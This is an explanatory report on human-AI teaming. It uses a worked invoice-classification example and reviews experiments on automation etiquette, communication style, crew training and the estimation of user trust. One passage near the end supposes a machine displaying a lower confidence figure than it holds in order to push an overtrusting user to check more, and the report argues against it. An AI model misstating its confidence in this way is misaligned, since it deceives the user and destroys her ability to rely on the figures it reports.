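An independent record lets a user check whether a machine's reports are true, but true reports save her no time if she ignores them. Completing the earlier example of 100 suggestions shows how much she can lose.

Suppose a machine suggests a category for each of 100 invoices and gets ten wrong. It marks 20 suggestions as unsure, and eight of the ten errors are among those 20. As before, reading a suggestion takes 20 seconds, checking it takes 100 (*c*), and redoing a wrong one takes 120 (*h*). An error that nobody catches wastes 620 seconds of somebody's time later (*L*). Checking saves time on average when *p*(*L* − *h*) > *c*, where *p* is the chance that the suggestion is wrong, so she should check any suggestion for which *p* is above 100 / (620 − 120), or 20 per cent. The marked suggestions are wrong 40 per cent of the time and the unmarked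 ones 2.5 per cent, so she should check only the marked ones. Without the marks, she would have to treat every suggestion as 10 per cent likely to be wrong, and she should check none.

The table gives the average number of seconds per invoice.

| What she checks | Reading | Checking | Redoing caught errors | Uncaught errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 × 620 = 62 | 82 |
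| Everything | 20 | 100 | 0.10 × 120 = 12 | 0 | 132 |
| The 20 marked suggestions | 20 | 0.20 × 100 = 20 | 0.08 × 120 = 9.6 | 0.02 × 620 = 12.4 | 62 |
| 20 suggestions marked at random | 20 | 0.20 × 100 = 20 | 0.02 × 120 = 2.4 | 0.08 × 620 = 49.6 | 92 |

Without marks, she spends 82 seconds an invoice if she never checks and 132 if she always does. Adding marks changes neither figure if it does not change what she does. If she ignores the marks, she still spends 82 seconds, and if she distrusts the machine so much that she checks everything anyway, she still spends 132. Only when she believes the marks and acts on them does the average fall to 62, which saves 33 minutes per 100 invoices compared with never checking. (She could get down to 56.4 seconds by classifying the marked invoices by hand straight away, since their error rate is above the one in six at which working by hand beats checking.)

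In the last row, she believes marks that mean nothing and spends 92 seconds an invoice, ten more than if she had ignored them. The marks therefore help only if they are accurate and she trusts them, and trusting inaccurate marks does harm. A designer who improves only the display, or only people's attitude to it, may see no gain and wrongly conclude that the improvement was a bad idea.

Few experiments have studied communication and trust together. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 studies of human-AI teams from 2015 to 2025, and their summary lists only two under both topics, one set in aviation and the other in a game. The true number is probably higher. Four other entries pair trust with explainability, which is a form of communication, but counting them would bring the total to only six. The reviewers may also have missed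 work on "human-autonomy" teams because they searched for "human-AI teaming" and "human-AI collaboration".

### Manners and reliability

Parasuraman and Miller (2004) varied an automated adviser's etiquette and its reliability in the same experiment. They use "etiquette" to mean the conventions that let people read meaning and intent into behaviour. They tested one part of it, whether the adviser interrupts and hurries its user. Their 16 participants, some of them pilots, flew a simulated aircraft with a joystick and managed its fuel by hand while the adviser monitored the engines. When the adviser detected a possible fault, it displayed a message naming the readings to check and a likely cause.

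The polite adviser gave five seconds' warning before each message. It stayed silent if the participant was already looking at the right reading, and it waited until they had finished with the current suggestion before giving the next. The rude adviser gave no warning, told people to do what they were already doing, and gave the next suggestion before they had finished with the current one. Each version was right about either six or eight malfunctions in ten.

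Participants diagnosed more faults correctly with the more reliable adviser (p < 0.01) and with the polite one (p < 0.05). They did almost as well with a polite adviser that was right 60% of the time as with a rude one that was right 80% of the time. Their trust ratings followed the same pattern, so politeness raised trust in an adviser that was no more accurate. The difference between the polite, less reliable adviser and the rude, more reliable one was not significant, but with 16 participants that is weak evidence that the two were equal.

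Parasuraman and Miller tested whether any interruption would have done the same harm by giving four more people general reminders, such as not to forget the engines. How intrusive the reminders were had no significant effect. They conclude that the harm came from nagging people about a task already under way. Four people are too few to establish that, but the explanation fits the earlier calculation about volunteered information. The polite adviser left out messages that nobody needed, so a larger share of what it sent was useful. Better timing may have improved the diagnoses directly, and the higher trust may have been a by-product.

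Good manners could raise trust in a poor machine and lead people to stop checking it. If the invoice machine were wrong 40 per cent of the time, accepting everything would take 20 + 0.40 × 620 = 268 seconds an invoice, against 120 for working by hand. Parasuraman and Miller reply that performance and trust were both highest when the adviser was reliable as well as polite, so a polite machine still needs to be accurate. Their participants also avoided the danger because much of the advice was about where to look, so a person who trusted the adviser more would also have looked at more evidence. This may not apply elsewhere, since a polite machine that offers finished answers gives people less reason to look.

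In a later experiment, bad manners could also make people rely on automation more. *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024) used the same two levels of reliability, 60 and 80 per cent, and compared automation that only organises information with automation that recommends a decision. The increased reliance improved people's performance when the automation recommended decisions with 80 per cent reliability, its most capable setting, but they also reported a higher workload and less confidence in themselves.

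The lower confidence may explain the greater reliance. If people choose between a machine and their own judgement by comparing the two, as in Gao and Lee's model, a machine that hurries and interrupts them can make them rely on it more by making them doubt themselves, even if they don't trust it more. A designer who measured only reliance would have mistaken the rude version for the more trusted one. The extra reliance improves people's performance if the machine is better than they are and worsens it if not.

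A US Army experiment found that a robot's communication style made less difference than how busy people were. Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming*, had 32 people guard the area around a building and report people and vehicles that entered the area, while a simulated robot searched inside. The robot regularly asked whether it had understood the situation correctly, and participants confirmed or corrected it. The exchanges were directive (dominant and precise) for 15 participants and nondirective (friendlier and more tactful, with more back-and-forth) for the other 17. Everyone did one session in which a new person or vehicle appeared about every ten seconds and another in which one appeared about every five.

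Wright and colleagues conclude that task load affected performance more than communication style did, and that neither changed how much people said they trusted the robot. Style did make some difference in the faster session, when people were busier. The nondirective group took an average of 6.0 seconds to identify a dangerous person, and the directive group took 4.0. A friendly exchange that takes longer can apparently draw attention away from the task.

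The result on trust is weak evidence that style never matters. With so few participants, several of the tests had less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. Participants' answers to the robot also did not affect the outcome of the simulation, which gave them little reason to form a view of it as a partner. Preferences may also differ between groups. Wright and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Rau and colleagues in which Chinese participants trusted a robot more, and accepted more of its suggestions, when it spoke indirectly. German participants rated the indirect robot much lower and were less likely to follow it, so a single "polite" setting would have suited only one of the two groups.

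Etiquette also covers when a machine should send an unrequested message. Parasuraman and Miller apply this idea to the grounding of the *Royal Majesty*. The cable from the ship's GPS antenna had frayed, and the autopilot switched to estimating the ship's position without correcting for wind and tide. The display did not show this change prominently. In their interpretation, the crew took the absence of a warning to mean that all was well because they would expect a human navigator to report a lost signal at once.

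### Training crews to communicate and training them to trust

The experiment with simulated drone crews is the closest test of whether to work on communication or trust. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) divided the 30 crews described earlier into three groups of ten. Every crew received half an hour of slides and a 40-minute practice mission, then flew five missions with the scripted pilot.

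The control group learned only the basics. The second group received coordination training, which builds on entrainment, where one member's communication habits spread through a team. Its slides explained what information each crew member held and encouraged people to share it. In the practice mission, the pilot waited only 20 seconds, instead of 60, before sending or requesting the facts needed for the next photograph. The third group received calibration training. Its slides described the pilot as "still in development" and prone to mistakes, and said that crews would need to be persistent with it. During practice the pilot was slow to reply, and a researcher told the crew to resend the message because the pilot might be malfunctioning. From the first mission onwards, the pilot followed the same script for all three groups.

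The table compares each trained group with the control group.

| Measure | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot failures overcome | More (p = 0.024) | No improvement |
| Equipment failures overcome | No difference | No difference |
| Score for photographing targets quickly | Higher (p = 0.007) | No clear difference (p = 0.173) |
| Anticipation ratio | Higher (p = 0.030) | No difference (p = 0.517) |
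| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No clear difference (p = 0.164) | Higher (p = 0.002) |
| Eight-question trust scale | No difference | No difference |

The researchers had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures, by speeding up the exchange of missing readings, and calibration training to help with pilot failures. Coordination training helped with pilot failures instead. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a failing pilot mostly needed the same facts again, promptly and persistently, and the training had included practice in this. Equipment failures often required an unusual route, such as passing a message through a third person, which the training had not covered.

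Calibration training kept trust steadier on the single question, where agreement hardly changed between the first and last missions, but this did not help crews recover. The most likely reason is that only the pilot could steer the drone. Trust mainly affects whether people rely on a partner or do something else, and these crews could only rely on the pilot or give up. The same training might help more when people have another option, such as switching to manual mode or checking an invoice.

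The steadier trust was not necessarily better calibrated. The pilot failed in every mission after the first, and the researchers did not compare anyone's trust with how often the pilot was right. The training was meant to lower expectations at the start, but the groups differed significantly only at the end. A crew that had learned to dismiss failures would report the same trust as one that had predicted them correctly.

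The gains from coordination training are more convincing because they appear in several measures, but the statistics overstate some of them. The analysis of photographing speed uses more than 900 scores for individual targets, although training differed between only 30 crews. The anticipation ratio also rose partly because of how the pilot worked. It asked for facts only when nobody had sent them in time, so it automatically asked fewer questions when people volunteered facts earlier.

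The experiment shows that communication and trust can change separately, since the crews that recovered from the most pilot failures finished with less trust in the pilot than the calibration group. No group received both kinds of training, so the experiment cannot show whether the two would work better together. They might reinforce each other, as accurate marks and trust do in the invoice example. But a crew that learns to expect failure might volunteer less information to the pilot and lose the benefit of coordination training.

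Testing for such an interaction requires a fourth group and more crews. The interaction is the gain from one training among crews that also had the other, minus the gain among crews that did not. Because this compares four averages instead of two, estimating it as precisely as the comparisons in the table takes twice as many crews in each group. The experiment would need 80 crews, each flying for a seven-hour day, which helps explain why nobody has run it yet.

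### Mapping who depends on whom

A designer can also start from the work, using interdependence analysis, a method that Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues developed in 2014. The designer breaks a job into tasks, lists the abilities each task requires, and records which teammate could perform it and whether the other teammate's support would be impossible, helpful or essential. The analysis also shows where teammates need to communicate, because when one supports another, at least one of them needs to know something about what the other is doing.

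Johnson and Bradshaw later added an entry for trust to the table. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, object that this covers trust only in whoever performs the task, and that a single entry is hard to assess or update. They replace it with three questions about each possible performer, who may be the person alone, the machine alone or the two together, and a "no" to any question rules that option out. The questions are whether the performer can do the task, whether they will do it, and whether outside circumstances, such as permissions and safety rules, allow it.

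In their example, a person and a kitchen robot make chips. The robot isn't allowed to hold a knife, so the person has to chop the potatoes alone. She doesn't know how to fry and is afraid of burns, so the robot has to fry alone. She is unwilling to peel potatoes by herself but will do it with the robot, so the robot can peel alone, peel with her help or share the job equally with her. The designer has to choose among the feasible arrangements in the table, weighing workload and time as well.

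The question about willingness is the useful addition because dividing labour by ability alone would miss that someone may be able to work with a machine but refuse to, or may accept help with a heavy box but resent it with a light one. The answers are also easy to revise after experience, so the table could serve as a shared record of what each teammate expects of the other.

However, a tick or a cross is too coarse for a machine that is sometimes wrong. The designer of the invoice system has to split a row like "classify invoices", because the machine would presumably get a tick and nothing in the row would suggest a need for marks.

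| Task | Who does it | What the other needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Classify invoices that the machine is sure of | Machine | Whether the error rate is still low |
| Classify invoices that it is unsure of | Person, with the machine's suggestion | Which invoices these are, and what makes them doubtful |
| Notice that the supplier list failed to load | Machine | That it happened, at once |
| Say which department placed an unusual order | Person | The answer, if the machine asks for it |

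Nobody has compared teams designed with and without the table, so there is no evidence that the method produces better teams. Centeio Jorge and colleagues tried an early version in two interviews with two researchers each, who found it useful but overwhelming to fill in. After shortening it, they held a discussion with two firefighters and three researchers, who used it to plan how a robot might search a burning building.

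A map should also not rely on people to ask for what they need. Wright and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Fong and colleagues in which people guided a robot through a congested area. They could ask it about its state and progress, but none did because they thought they could infer its state from how it moved. Some had misunderstood how it worked. The machine in the table above should therefore send the news about the supplier list without waiting for a question.

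### Estimating trust and adapting messages

A machine could also adjust its messages to how much the user trusts it, if that trust can be estimated. Questionnaires interrupt the work and usually come only after several minutes, so researchers have looked for signs of trust in people's behaviour, speech and bodies.

*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025) combined more signals than most studies. Twelve people each worked with a simulated system in four sessions on different days. The system decided whether satellite data showed troop movements, and participants could review the data before agreeing or disagreeing. Each session used a different version, which was right either 67 or 84 per cent of the time and explained its confidence in either terse or natural language. Sensors recorded heart activity, breathing,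 skin conductance, brain activity and eye movements, and the computer recorded every click. Participants also rated their trust on a sliding scale, giving 2,304 ratings in all.

The researchers fitted a model to some of the trials and tested it on the others. It achieved a Q² of 0.64, which means it accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in the test ratings. Its typical error was therefore about 60 per cent of their standard deviation (the square root of 0.36). If ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20, the model would typically be wrong by about 12 points, so it could detect a collapse in trust but not a small drift.

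The test used new trials from the same 12 people, and Rindfuss and colleagues say that future work should try the model on new people. The model also used surveys of each person's background and personality. With only 12 people, these details nearly identify each individual, so some of the accuracy may come from linking them to how trusting that person usually is. A system would not have that advantage with a new user. The method also relies on a cap of brain sensors, which few offices would ask staff to wear.

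Guo and Yang's running count came within about 0.07 of people's trust ratings on a 0-to-1 scale, but it needed every outcome and regular new ratings. Behaviour is easier to record, but it depends on more than trust. Rindfuss and colleagues note that clicks and glances vary with workload, fatigue and awareness of the situation, so a person who stops checking may trust the machine more or may just be tired.

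There is no comparable figure for how accurately speech and wording indicate trust, and the drone crews' shift from saying "please" to saying "it" was too uncertain to use as a measure. A language model could code such messages with less effort, but that would not show that the words track trust.

Designers of many systems may not need to estimate trust. In the invoice example, the software can directly record whether she checks the marked suggestions, which is what matters. The designer can use this log to narrow down which message might help, though not to explain her behaviour. If she skips the marked suggestions, the screen could show that eight of the last 20 marked suggestions were wrong. If she checks everything, it could show that an audit of 80 unmarked ones found two errors.

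Both messages are true whatever she believes, so showing one to the wrong person wastes only a few seconds of her time. Changing the content of a message is riskier. Suppose a designer tries to make an overtrusting user check more by having the machine display 60 per cent confidence as 40 per cent. The user may check more for a while. But the displayed figure now depends on her behaviour as well as on the invoice, so she can no longer use it to tell a doubtful suggestion from a good one. Once she notices, she has reason to doubt every figure the machine shows. A machine can safely change which facts it shows and when, as long as it doesn't alter them.

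### Whether reliability would be enough

Engineers may do better to make the machine more reliable and let trust follow. Without marks, a person who never checks spends on average 20 + 620*e* seconds an invoice, where *e* is the share of suggestions that are wrong. Good marks bring her time to 62 seconds, and she would match that without them if *e* fell to 42/620, or 6.8 per cent. If engineers can cut the error rate from 10 per cent to below 6.8 more cheaply than they can build accurate marks and teach people to use them, they should do that first. Marks are also useless when an uncaught error wastes little time. If it wasted less than 300 seconds, she should accept even the marked suggestions, because a 40 per cent chance of losing that time is an average loss of less than 120 seconds, which is how long the invoice takes by hand.

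Reliability saves time only if people rely on the machine, though. Suppose the error rate drops from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. A person who never checks now spends 26.2 seconds an invoice. Someone who still checks everything spends 20 + 100 + 1.2 = 121.2 seconds, which is slower than working without the machine. Removing nine errors in ten has saved them less than 11 seconds an invoice. They may eventually notice the improvement because they check so much, but a person who has switched the machine off will not.

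Improving a machine can make the team perform worse. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which an update made an AI more accurate but lowered the performance of the people working with it. They had learned when the old version tended to be wrong, and the update changed that pattern. Teams did best when what users had learned still applied after the update. Errors are also easier to anticipate when they follow a simple, stable pattern. One machine can therefore be more useful to a team than another with the same error rate, and users may need a message explaining what has changed when a machine is improved.

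Parasuraman and Miller's experiment also counts against relying on accuracy alone, since rude delivery worsened diagnosis and lowered trust even when the advice was right 80% of the time. The case for relying on accuracy alone is strongest when a machine's errors are very rare and do little harm, or when nobody could check its output anyway. In other cases, the error rate is only one of the factors that determine how long the work takes.

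### A specification for the invoice system

The following design combines these points for the machine in the running example. Its figures would need adjusting to a real office's costs, and nobody has tested the design as a whole.

**Unprompted messages.** The machine marks a suggestion when its estimated chance of error is above 20 per cent, the point at which checking becomes worthwhile, and adds a short reason, such as "new supplier" or "total does not match the order". It reports immediately when it loses something it depends on, such as the supplier list. After an update, it names the kinds of invoice it now handles differently. Once a week it shows how many marked suggestions proved wrong and how many errors an audit found among the unmarked ones. It sends nothing about routine successes or about an invoice that the user already has open for checking.

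The system asks the user only for facts that she probably knows and that would change the category, such as which department placed an order. A question that settles the category in 30 seconds replaces a 100-second check. The system holds questions until she finishes the current invoice. It does not ask her to approve unmarked suggestions, because they are nearly always right and approving them one after another would teach her to click without reading.

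A separate program that the machine cannot edit records each suggestion, whether it was marked, whether the user opened the original invoice, her final choice and any later correction. The program also picks one in 20 unmarked suggestions at random for a full check. With 80 unmarked suggestions per 100 invoices, that makes four checks. Each takes 103 seconds on average, including occasional redos, and saves 15.5 seconds by catching errors. The checks therefore raise the average time per invoice by 3.5 seconds, from 62 to 65.5.

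The audits are the only way to notice that unmarked suggestions have become unreliable, since nobody checks them otherwise. If three or more of the 20 audits in a batch of 500 invoices reveal an error, the office should start checking unmarked suggestions until someone finds the cause. At the usual error rate of 2.5 per cent, this would happen by chance in only about one batch in 80. If the rate had risen to 20 per cent, it would happen about 79 per cent of the time. A rise to 10 per cent would usually go unnoticed in a single batch, so the office should also keep a running total over several batches.

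The office compares the shares of marked and unmarked suggestions that the user checks, and counts how many right and wrong suggestions she accepts. Every month it also asks her how many of the next 20 marked suggestions she expects to be wrong, and how many of the next 80 unmarked ones. Answers near eight and two would mean that her trust is well calibrated and has good resolution. Answers of two and eight would mean that she expects the same error rate in both groups and has learned nothing from the marks.

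Leaving the audits aside, the time per invoice and the log together help locate a fault.

| Seconds per invoice | What the log shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| About 62 | She checks the marked suggestions, and about 40 per cent are wrong | Nothing |
| About 82 | She accepts marked suggestions unchecked | Show her how often marked suggestions are wrong, and ask whether she has time to check |
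| About 92 | She checks the marked suggestions, but only about 10 per cent are wrong | Repair the marks, and tell her to ignore them until then |
| About 132 | She checks everything | Show her the audit results for unmarked suggestions |

Before introducing the system, the office could compare four groups of staff. One would get plain suggestions, one would get marks, one would practise on past invoices to learn how often the machine is wrong, and one would get both marks and practice. If the last group did no better than the group with marks alone, the office could drop the practice.
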